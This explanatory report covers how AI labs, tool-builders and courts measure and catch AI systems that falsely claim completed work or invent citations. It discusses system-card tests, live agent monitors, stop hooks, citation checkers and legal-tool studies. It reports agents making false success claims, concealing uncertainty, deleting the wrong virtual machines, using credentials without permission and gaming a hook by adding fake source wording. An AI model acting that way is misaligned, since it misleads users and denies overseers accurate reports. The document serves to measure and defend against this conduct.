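OpenAI ran similar tests for the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026. The coding test counts misleading statements in the model's final response, including false claims that it completed an action, had access to a tool, ran a check or was still working in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. This ratio doesn't show how common the behaviour is, since rates of 40% and 10% would give the same ratio as rates of 4% and 1%.

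In the search test, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. When OpenAI published the card, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. An appendix from 29 September gives the rates as 77.8% and 1.6%, a ratio of almost 49. OpenAI had slightly updated the test a week earlier, which may explain why the ratio rose nearly fivefold.

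Astra's failure rate also depends on how much time it has. When OpenAI gave it a simulated time budget instead of a reasoning budget, it failed 3.0% of the time with four minutes, 3.3% with either thirty minutes or four hours, and 2.5% with a year. These differences are small compared with the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.8% in 2026 and the 11% that gpt-5-thinking scored with broken browsing tools in 2025 does not show that OpenAI's models became seven times more deceptive in a year, because the two tests counted different things. The 2025 test counted responses that a classifier labeled deceptive, while the 2026 test counts any failure to mention the missing tool. If a user asks who wrote a recent report and the model answers correctly from memory without mentioning search, it fails the 2026 test without having made a false statement. The user should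 know that nobody checked the answer, but leaving this out is different from falsely claiming to have searched.

OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to elicit dishonesty. It also ran the tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its own products. It warns against expecting the same rates in ordinary use.

### Simulated use

For estimates closer to ordinary use, OpenAI simulates deployment by cutting off past conversations at a certain point and having the new model write the next response, which a monitor then labels. In the simulation for the GPT-5.6 card, which used ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its completion of work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. OpenAI found no calculator hacking in the simulation.

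The 30% figure is only moderately strong evidence. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.5 differed from that model's real traffic by a factor of 1.5 in the median category, slightly more than the reported difference between the models. Some of that error should cancel out because both models went through the same simulation. But OpenAI also used a loose significance level of 0.1 and didn't correct for the number of categories, so some differences could easily be due to chance.

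For Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4. It rated 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's as 1 or 2. Low-severity cases typically involve exaggerated confidence or success, and deception was among the categories that became less common. The monitor tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour, including unauthorised transfers of data, so the 13.62% isn't a rate of false reports.

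The simulation may make Astra look better than it is. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and such awareness might make a model report its work more honestly. OpenAI checked this for severe misbehaviour by excluding tasks in which either model showed such awareness, and Astra's advantage remained. It reports no such check for low-severity flags, which would include most exaggerated claims of success.

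### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic's category of input hallucinations covers part of the same problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the summary of the Mythos Preview card, defines these as cases in which Claude misrepresents its own context, either by claiming to have tools it lacks or by inventing the content of missing inputs. Anthropic tests for them with two sets of 500 prompts. OpenAI's missing-image test would fit this definition, but a false claim to have run a test might not if the agent had a tool for running tests.

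The share of code summaries that are dishonest is closer to a count of false success claims. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. A blog post by Digital Applied (2026), citing the card, reports that 4.6% of the new model's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That figure is second-hand, and its meaning depends on whether dishonesty includes only false claims, such as reporting a test run that never happened, or also omissions, such as leaving out a known bug. The older model's rate is so high that the test probably uses situations chosen to provoke dishonesty, as OpenAI's does. Even so, 4.6% can't be compared with gpt-5-thinking's 17% on OpenAI's coding test, because the two companies used different tasks and graders.

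Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports a much lower figure from monitoring the model's internal use, but that figure doesn't include false reports of success. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic separately found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, which OpenAI would class as deception.

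### From measurement to live monitoring

According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used training rewards meant to make false reports less common, then used the monitor to measure how often deception still occurred. The card doesn't describe a flag that warned users or blocked responses, so these measurements didn't protect the people who received false reports.

By early 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its own staff's coding agents with a system that ran on GPT-5.4. AiNews reports that the system flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes, and that deception and concealed uncertainty were among the most common kinds. IT Brief UK reports that it covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff for review. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests.

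OpenAI also claimed that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but weak evidence that the monitor catches false reports of completed work in particular. Employees can report only what they notice, and they are likely to miss a convincing false claim that the tests passed. The monitor's recall on unnoticed cases could be much lower.

In September, OpenAI extended monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. According to the Astra card, the system reads the agent's reasoning, actions and output, along with the user's input. It looks for signs that the agent is acting outside the user's intended instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or making unrequested destructive changes. If it detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then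 review what happened and decide whether to resume. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their security teams.

OpenAI doesn't list false reports among the examples of what this system looks for, and doesn't say that they trigger a pause. Most false reports probably don't, since OpenAI describes exaggerated success as usually low in severity and reserves automatic pauses for potentially high-severity cases. There may be exceptions, because the GPT-5.6 card lists the equation that GPT-5.6 Sol never computed alongside two plainly serious incidents, in which the model ran a destructive clean-up on the wrong virtual machines and used credentials without permission.

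A false report could reach the user even if it triggered a pause, because the monitor runs alongside the agent without holding back its messages. An agent usually reports success in its last message, so the user may have read that the tests passed before the monitor reacts. A rule that stops the agent from finishing its turn can act before the user sees the report.

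## A coding-agent monitor whose block rate was a logging error

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a rule of this kind as a small program called a stop hook. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code runs the hook when the agent has finished its reply and is about to end its turn. The hook receives the text of the reply and the location of the session's transcript. If it returns the decision "block" with a reason, the agent receives the reason as an instruction and continues working.

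The hook runs after the agent has written its reply, so a person watching the screen may already have read a false claim. The hook is more useful to someone who leaves the agent working alone and later reads only its last message.

### A hook that looks for "done"

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix the renewal button on the library's website, and the agent ends with "Done. All tests pass." A simple hook would deal with this reply in three steps:

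1. It searches the reply for phrases such as "done", "fixed" or "tests pass". If it finds none, the agent may stop.
2. It searches the session for a command that could verify the claim, such as `npm test` or `pytest`, which run a project's tests. If it finds one, the agent may stop.
3. Otherwise it returns the agent to work with a message such as "You reported success without running the tests. Run them, or say that you didn't."

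This is a crude version of a check against the tool record. The word search raises false alarms on replies such as "I haven't done the tests yet", which contains "done". It also misses replies such as "Here are the files I added", which imply success without claiming it.

The command search can also accept an unsupported claim, because a command may have run without showing that the claim is true. *How 3 Claude Code Hook Strategies Compare for Preventing False-Completion*, a post by Ian, a developer who sells hooks, gives the example of an agent that reports passing tests even though its test files contain only stubs and the test command prints "0 tests ran".

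Even a real pass doesn't prove that the code works. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which a coding agent had passed a test that it ran itself. In 52% of them, the agent had run the file or module that holds the benchmark's hidden tests, yet 28% of the patches from those runs failed the hidden tests. In those failed runs, the agent could truthfully write "the tests pass" but not "fixed".

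Some hooks look for evidence only in the reply itself, which makes them easier to satisfy. A simplified hook that Ian prints accepts any reply that names a testing tool, so "All tests pass, I ran npm test" gets through whether or not the agent ran anything. An early version of *claimproof*, a free tool for checking agents' claims, accepted the word "pass" as evidence, so the claim "All tests pass" counted as evidence for itself. Its developers caught the bug because they require every check to have at least one example it must flag and one it must leave alone.

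A block doesn't guarantee a correction. After eight continuations in a row without a tool call, Claude Code overrides the next block and ends the turn. Some hooks let the agent stop sooner. Ian's *Stop Claude Code from lying about completion* provides a hook that stops the agent from ending its turn if files have changed and the agent hasn't logged a verification in the last five minutes. To avoid an endless loop, the hook lets the agent stop on its second attempt without checking anything. A logged block from this hook therefore shows only that the agent had to continue once.

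### The 76% block rate

One unnamed operator has published figures from a stop hook in live use. The operator seems to be a hotel investment business, since its agents prepare documents for lenders and its system checks hotels' room counts. It calls the system the "Anti-Fabrication Runtime". In June 2026 it published an audit, *Why the Anti-Fabrication System Keeps Failing* (2026), dated 6 June, and a page of statistics, *Fabrication Monitor Stats* (2026), dated 15 June.

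The system had logged 1,638 events since 6 April. The most common was a claim of completion, such as "done" or "shipped", without evidence. Each row had a "blocked" field, which was "true" in 76% of rows, so the hook appeared to have stopped the agent about three times out of four.

The database filled in "true" whenever the logging software left the field empty, and until 8 June the software always left it empty. The operator began recording the real value that day. From then until 15 June, the hook scanned 417 events and blocked 45, or 10.8%.

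The default accounts for almost the whole of the apparent rate:

- 1,638 − 417 = 1,221 earlier rows, which read as blocked by default
- 1,221 + 45 = 1,266 rows that read as blocked in total
- 1,266 / 1,638 = 77.3%

This is about one percentage point above the published figure. The audit probably explains the difference. On 6 June it found that 1,043 of 1,056 rows were marked as blocked. Excluding the other 13 brings the total to 1,253 rows, or just under 76.5%, which rounds to 76%.

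The 10.8% rate can't be applied to the missing months because the older rows don't record what the hook did. The true block rate for the whole period could be anywhere from 2.7% (45 of 1,638) to about 77%. A default of "false" would have produced a rate of 2.7%, which would have been just as baseless and perhaps harder to notice. A default of "unknown" would have made the gap obvious. Ian's hook mostly avoids the problem by writing "STOP_BLOCKED" or "STOP_ALLOWED" when it makes a decision, but it writes nothing when it lets the agent through on the second attempt.

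The hotel operator could have found the error on the first day by sending its hook one harmless reply and one unsupported claim, because the log would have marked both as "blocked". The script that produces the results in *Bounded Loops* (2026), which concerns software that runs agents, includes a similar test. It prints nothing until it has run one case that should finish and one that should halt, and confirmed that each did.

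Hooks can also fail to block anything. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) described a software-rebuilding tool whose hooks "mechanically enforced" its rules. According to a correction in October 2026, the hook supplied for one of those rules had crashed on every call and blocked nothing. For most events, Claude Code lets the agent continue when a hook fails, so a broken hook can look like one that has found nothing to block. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) therefore advises users to test what happens when a hook fails as well as when it blocks.

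### What the 10.8% measures

The corrected figure of 10.8% is still only the share of events the monitor blocked. The operator doesn't report that anyone checked whether the 45 blocked events were fabrications or whether the other 372 were sound, so the true fabrication rate could be well above or below 10.8%.

The operator may also have changed what it logs. Up to the audit, the log grew by about 17 rows a day, which are labelled "hits" in the audit. From 8 June it grew by at least 52 rows a day, which are labelled "scanned" on the statistics page. If the new rows include replies that the hook checked and found harmless, that alone would lower the block rate.

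The operator describes the blocks as "trending down", from 19 on 8 June to 1 on 15 June. But the operator generated the page on 15 June, so the last count may not cover the full day. Fewer blocks could also mean that the agent had less work to do, or that it had started to phrase its claims in ways the hook accepts.

### What else the audit found

For the audit, the operator gave the same prompt to four language models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.4 and an instance of Claude Opus 4.8 called Woz, which had built the system. Besides the faulty field, the audit lists these problems:

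- The hook compared numbers with a hand-edited file of facts about each hotel, and the file contradicted itself. The log contains flags against one hotel for not matching 143 rooms and, at other times, for not matching 127.
- The file's top-priority rule told the agent never to calculate occupancy, average daily rate or revenue per available room. No line of the hook's code read that rule.
- A counter reported an unbroken streak without fabrications. The table behind it had stopped updating on 31 May, while the live log gained 11 hits on 6 June alone.
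- Wording that looked like a source satisfied the check. An agent could put a number in the punctuation used for computer code, or add "per Ace", without opening any document.

The last fault is the most damaging for a hook that sends the agent back to work. An agent told that its claim lacks a source can add two words much more easily than it can find a source. The number of blocks then falls, but the fabrications stay in the text.

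Parts of the audit are weak evidence. The prompt included the claim that the hook had blocked 1,015 of 1,028 recent hits, and the three outside models repeated this as fact. Only Woz, which could query the live database, found that the software had never set the field used for that count. All four models agreed that the operator should scrap the hook, but they all started from the same description, which included the false number.

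Woz was also reviewing its own work, which makes the faults it admitted more believable, but it could have overlooked others. Outsiders can't verify most of the list because the operator hasn't published the database or the code. They can check whether the default-value explanation fits the published totals, which it does, as shown above.

### Alerts, confirmed fabrications and ledgers

The operator kept its detector's hits in what it called a "lie log" and turned some of them into new rules for the agent. In GPT-5.4's assessment, false alarms were becoming policy. The audit's remedy is to record a "detector alert" separately from a "confirmed fabrication", and to judge the system by confirmed errors in outgoing documents and by human corrections. Under this scheme, the 45 blocks count as 45 alerts, and the number of confirmed fabrications is unknown until someone reviews them.

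Reviewers also need a label for cases they can't settle. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, labels an agent's claim to have verified its work as false only if the evidence contradicts it, and as "unresolved" if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. Rerunning the tests later doesn't settle the question, because a pass now doesn't show what the agent checked then. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) similarly separates overclaiming from lying. An agent that claims to have finished when its work passes under half of the hidden tests has claimed too much, but this doesn't prove that it lied about its own tests.

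The audit proposes that each outgoing document have an evidence ledger, a table with one entry for each important number. An entry for a hotel's size might contain the value 127, the unit "rooms", the name of the sales brochure and the page. Software would build the draft from these entries and mark any missing number "unknown". Another program would confirm that every number in the draft matches an entry before the document goes out. The audit also recommends giving the agent the source documents before asking for figures, because the operator had often asked without supplying them.

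The ledger is a better design than the word search, but if the agent writes the entries, it can invent a page reference as easily as a room count. A program or a person therefore has to check each entry against the brochure. Ian's hook has the same weakness, since the agent can write the "VERIFIED" line without running a test.

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a stricter version in which software records the result of each tool call as a receipt. The agent can finish only if every required claim cites receipts. A separate program then checks that the calls succeeded and concern the right subject and dates, and it repeats any calculation.

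In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, this system never ended with an unsupported answer, while a comparison system did so 40 times. It also completed slightly more runs with proper support, 97 of 132 compared with 92, but took about one extra step per run. These are good results, but the tasks were synthetic, and Liu designed both the checks and the faults they had to catch. Each task also came with a trusted list of the claims that needed support, which someone would have to write for a real lender's document.

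### The lack of controlled tests

No controlled study of a word-matching stop hook appears to exist. In such a study, agents would do the same tasks with and without the hook, and people would check the final reports without knowing whether the hook was used. The available figures come from weaker tests.

Ian reports two scores for *no-vibes*, a word-matching hook by another developer, on transcripts of several AI agents working together. Its F1 was 0.815 against human labels on 19 transcripts, and 0.308 against a language model's labels on 954. Recall on the larger set was 48.6%, which together with the F1 implies a precision of about 23%. Ian attributes the lower score to noise in the model's labels. That may be partly right, but 19 human-labeled transcripts are too few to tell how much of the difference the noise explains.

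*claimproof*'s developers ran their check on 18,008 agent runs that ended in a confident claim of success. Of these runs, 69.8% had failed the project's tests. The failure rate was 83.0% for claims without evidence and 69.2% for claims with some. These rates imply that only about 5% of the claims lacked evidence, so the check would have flagged about 6% of the failed runs. This suggests that most wrong claims of success come with something that looks like evidence. The 6% isn't the check's recall for fabricated statements, because some of the agents in the failed runs may have reported their own tests honestly.

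The nearest controlled test concerns a stronger mechanism. Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, built a system that can declare a task done only after it has run a check and the check has passed. A fabrication here means a "done" that separate, withheld tests reject. The system fabricated in 0.95% of 1,050 runs, compared with 25.05% for StateFlow, a similar system without the compulsory check. (Deng's first test had put the comparison systems at 100%, because a rejected setting had left them with no output and the scoring program counted each empty result as a fabrication.)

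Much of the improvement came from stopping runs before the agent did any work. Another part of the system inspected the agent's plan first and rejected it in 866 of the 1,050 runs. About 11% of the system's claims of success were false, compared with 47% of StateFlow's. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, Deng's system solved none of the tasks in 750 runs and falsely declared success in five.

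## Invented citations in legal research tools, court filings and papers

Lawyers and researchers support their statements with citations, which a language model can also invent. Checking a citation means finding out whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the statement. Software can often do the first by looking the work up in a database, but the second requires someone to read it.

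Suppose a brief says that a landlord must return a deposit within 14 days, and cites *Smith v. Jones*. If no court decided a case of that name, the citation is fabricated. If *Smith v. Jones* is a real case about a dog bite, the citation passes a check that only looks up whether the case exists, even though the case doesn't support the statement. A real case about deposits might not support it either, because it comes from another state or a higher court has since overruled it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues for judging each legal claim together with the authority cited for it, taking the jurisdiction and date into account.

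### Looking up a reference

Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list references they consider invented, all from papers at a leading machine-learning conference. They work for GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text and citations. One reference on the list has the title "Fast inference from transformers via speculative decoding", the authors Yair Leviathan, Clemens Rosenbaum and Slav Petrov, and the venue ICML 2023, another large conference. A typical checker would handle it like this:

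1. It splits the reference into authors, title, venue, year and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication).
2. It searches for the closest real work. The free tool that Abbonato (2026) presents in *CheckIfExist* uses three scholarly databases: Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.
3. It compares the fields. Here the title, venue and year match a real paper, but the only author detail that matches is the surname Leviathan.
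4. It turns the comparison into a verdict. The tool in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) grades a citation as trustworthy, partially supported or likely fabricated.

Whether this reference counts as invented depends on the rule. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) counts only references whose titles don't exist, so it would not count this one. Neither would *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of papers from ACL conferences on computational linguistics. When the auditors found a similar real paper, they called the reference invented only if at least two details, such as the authors and the venue, were wrong. GPTZero does count this reference as invented. According to its comments, about a dozen of its 100 references have the title of a real paper, so a count based only on titles would leave them out.

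References to real works can also fail the lookup. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes a manual check of many unmatched references. The two main causes were non-academic sources and references that the software had split badly. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five checkers on documents that contained invented citations. The tools often gave useful warnings, but their results were inconsistent, partly because the databases had gaps and incomplete records.

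A checker that requires an exact match will flag real titles that contain typing mistakes. For example, "Deep leaning" is missing one of the 13 characters in "Deep learning", so a simple similarity score would be 12/13, or 92%. The checker would accept this typo with a threshold of 90% but not 95%. But a lower threshold also accepts more invented titles, because models often produce titles that closely resemble real ones.

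A reference that a search fails to match may still be real. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, a search of 904 references found no matching title for 239. The researchers then searched by hand, and called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid record and some of its details were demonstrably fabricated. They didn't count a reference with missing authors if the rest was correct and identified a real work.

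*LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates the overall share of hallucinated references rather than judging each one. Its baseline is the share of references that matched nothing before language models came into wide use, and it counts any later excess as hallucinated. If 4% went unmatched then and 4.5% do now (hypothetical figures), the estimate is 0.5%. Subtracting the baseline removes the usual false alarms, much as the correction for flag rates does, but only if the false-alarm rate has stayed the same. A growing habit of citing web pages or software would look like hallucination. The researchers applied the method to four collections, including one of about 1.5 million preprints, and found a sharp rise from 2023.

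### GPTZero's scans of conference papers

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Its tool flags any citation it can't find online, and a person then decides whether the citation is invented. The company published 100 confirmed cases from 51 or 53 papers (its page gives both numbers). That is about 1.1% of the papers it scanned, but the company says it found hundreds of cases, so the true share may be higher. The month before, it had reported 50 invented citations in papers under review for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference.

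GPTZero claims to catch 99 of every 100 "flawed citations" but doesn't describe the test behind that figure. It says only that its false-positive rate is "higher" than its miss rate. It is also unclear what the figure covers, because elsewhere on the page GPTZero uses "flawed" for ordinary human errors and "hallucinated" for inventions. A high catch rate is believable for works that don't exist, since the tool flags whatever it can't find. It is less certain for references that attach the wrong authors to a real title.

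GPTZero gives no false-positive rate, and the rate could be high enough to make most flags wrong. If each paper has 50 references, GPTZero checked about 242,000. A tool that failed to find 1% of the genuine ones would raise about 2,400 false flags, compared with a few hundred invented references. The accuracy of the published list would then depend mostly on the people who reviewed the flags. They work for GPTZero, which gains customers when it finds invented references and recommends the tool to conference chairs on the same page.

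According to Fortune (2026), GPTZero's Edward Tian argued that checking citations is a different problem from detecting AI-written text, which is notorious for false positives. He is right that a citation can be looked up, but GPTZero's definition of an invented citation also requires a guess about whether a model or a person made the mistake, because it covers errors that are common in model output and rare in human writing. One listed reference omits two authors of a real paper and adds another, which a careless person could also do. In another case, the researchers replied that they had made a mistake in generating the reference and supplied the work they had meant to cite. GPTZero added their correction to its page.

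GPTZero's figures also can't be compared directly with those from *HalluCitation Matters*, which reports 300 affected papers. Its auditors stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one invented reference, so they didn't count the total number of invented references.

### What conferences and arXiv do about them

ICLR 2026 ran an automated reference checker on submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations without sending them to review, according to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for such checkers. The conference reported that the checker had a significant false-positive rate. Shmatko and colleagues write that under the NeurIPS policy on language models, a hallucinated citation is grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance.

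A conference that rejects papers over a single invented citation needs people to confirm each flagged reference. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of genuine references, independently of one another, the chance that an honest paper with 50 references gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is still about 5%.

arXiv, where many researchers post papers before peer review, clarified its penalties in May 2026. Its code of conduct already made authors responsible for everything in a paper, however they had produced it, as Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, explained in a post quoted by FlowingData (2026). An author who submits unchecked model output now risks a one-year ban. After that, a reputable venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

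CERN Courier (2026) calls arXiv's policy a one-strike rule. It applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. Examples include citations to papers that don't exist and leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. The rule depends on the strength of the evidence and doesn't require a particular number of bad references. Some entries on GPTZero's list would probably meet that standard, such as a reference whose first author is "Firstname Lastname", but a reference that only omits one author of a real paper probably wouldn't.

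Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The number of bans will therefore depend on how much checking arXiv does and how many authors submit invented references.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations in its legal research product, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three products from these companies in *Hallucination-Free?*. All three retrieve documents and write an answer from them.

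The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, tested the products with 202 questions. Eighty were general legal research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The team registered the questions publicly before the test, so it couldn't pick questions it had already seen the products get wrong.

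Magesh and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. A misgrounded answer is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, instead of *Obergefell v. Hodges*. The researchers class correct answers without citations, and refusals to answer, as incomplete rather than hallucinated.

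| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 45% |

The last column follows from the other three. Ask Practical Law AI has the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI over all questions only because it so often gives no complete answer. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when answering without a legal database, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's answers had more chances to contain an error because they were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

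People graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently labelled 48 of them, and the labels matched 85.4% of the time, which is good agreement for legal work. A gap of a few percentage points between products would still be hard to trust, but the gap between 17% and 33% is much wider.

These rates don't measure how often the products invented a case, because many of the errors concern real cases that would pass an existence check. Westlaw's tool, for instance, cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI gave a real case by another judge. Magesh and colleagues point out that a product could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* and its citations would still count as hallucination-free in LexisNexis's narrow sense.

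A source check of the kind that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell would miss some of these errors too. If a product faithfully summarises an overruled case it has retrieved, the answer matches its source, but the Stanford graders would mark it as hallucinated because they compared answers with the law in force. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software suppresses citations to overruled cases, which would leave readers with nothing to look up when the statement is most likely to be wrong.

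### The companies' objections

The first version of the Stanford study left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested Ask Practical Law AI on questions it wasn't meant for, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The Stanford team replied that the company had refused its requests for access to the Westlaw tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) raised the fair complaint that this version challenged a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero" without mentioning that he was talking about the Westlaw tool.

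Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the product it had recommended hallucinated on 33% of the questions but gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI. Mike Dahn, the company's head of Westlaw product management, replied in a post that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy and that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask.

The second point is partly right, since few lawyers ask about fictional judges. But the products did best on the false-premise questions and also hallucinated on ordinary research and bar exam questions, so unusual questions can't explain most of the result. The 90% figure is hard to assess because the post doesn't include the questions or the graded answers. Two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements, which is a sound procedure, but Thomson Reuters chose the questions and sells the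 product.

LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower rate and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover that version. LexisNexis also said that when a citation has no link, the company couldn't validate it against its data, and that the product explains this to users. A link shows only that the document exists, so the reader still has to open it to find out what it says.

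Part of the dispute is over the word "hallucination". Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, prefers "errors" or "inaccuracies" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. This objection is reasonable for the Stanford figures, since a reader who sees "33% hallucinated" could easily think that a third of the answers cite cases that don't exist.

### Newer tests

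The Stanford results describe products from March to May 2024. Magesh and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 with the same data and the same range of rates, which writers in 2026 still quote.

In its *VLAIR* test from October 2025, Vals AI gave 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and had no incorrect elements. Vals AI scored the quality of its sources separately. Alexi reports that its product was accurate on 80% of the questions and the lawyers on 71%. The remaining 20% can include questions the product didn't answer, so it isn't a hallucination rate. Vals AI recorded several failures to answer, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

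These results don't show whether Lexis+ AI or Westlaw has improved, because the market leaders are missing from the report, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part and then kept its results private. If companies can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to be higher than those of the market as a whole.

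Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. Das and colleagues point to recent benchmarks in which legal AI systems invented citations or gave answers that didn't match the documents they had retrieved. In April, a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), though a single brief can't establish an error rate.

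General chatbots haven't steadily improved at citing either. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

### What Charlotin's database counts

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known list of court cases involving invented material, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He says a case qualifies if the court found or implied that a party had relied on content hallucinated by AI. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. He makes some exceptions for decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call.

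The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By October, *Commit or Abstain?* reported 2,203 cases in what appears to be the same database, 1,264 of them (57%) from 2026.

Each entry is one case, however many errors it contains. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases, but these 18 errors add only one to the total.

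Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that 53% of the 3,609 errors the company LawDistrict reviewed were citations to cases that don't exist. Another 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations. If those percentages are typical, a check that only looks up case names would miss nearly half of the errors that courts notice.

The database can't show how common invented citations are, because it doesn't record how many filings contain none. It also leaves out many filings that contain invented citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a law blog, gives three reasons: many invented citations go unnoticed, courts don't mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online.

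The rapid growth is also hard to interpret. More people may be filing AI-written documents, but judges may be checking more citations, and more readers may be sending cases to Charlotin, whose database is partly crowd-sourced. Charlotin has used the database to develop a reference checker, PelAIkan, so he too has an interest in the problem. However, anyone can look up the decisions he lists.

### One invention or a score

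Judges have imposed very different penalties. In *Mata*, the lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000, largely because they defended the invented cases when challenged and submitted fake copies of the opinions. In May 2026, a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 over seven false or misrepresented quotations and sent him on a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). After a clerk caught other false quotations in the first draft, the lawyer had asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The largest penalty in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) is $109,700 in sanctions and costs, for a lawyer in Oregon.

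Lawyers were responsible for the accuracy of their filings, however they were written, long before chatbots existed, and all of these lawyers broke that rule. Some courts now spell out what it involves. One state rule, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

Neither that duty nor arXiv's rule sets a minimum number of invented citations, so one confirmed invention could be enough for a penalty. Software that acts on an overall score can pass a brief with one invented citation if the other 19 are sound. A law firm that wants to avoid sanctions therefore needs to have each citation judged separately, and someone to read the cases that the software finds.

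## Texas and Pieces Technologies: an advertised hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises a patient's condition and treatment from the medical record. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, and had to defend that claim to the state of Texas.

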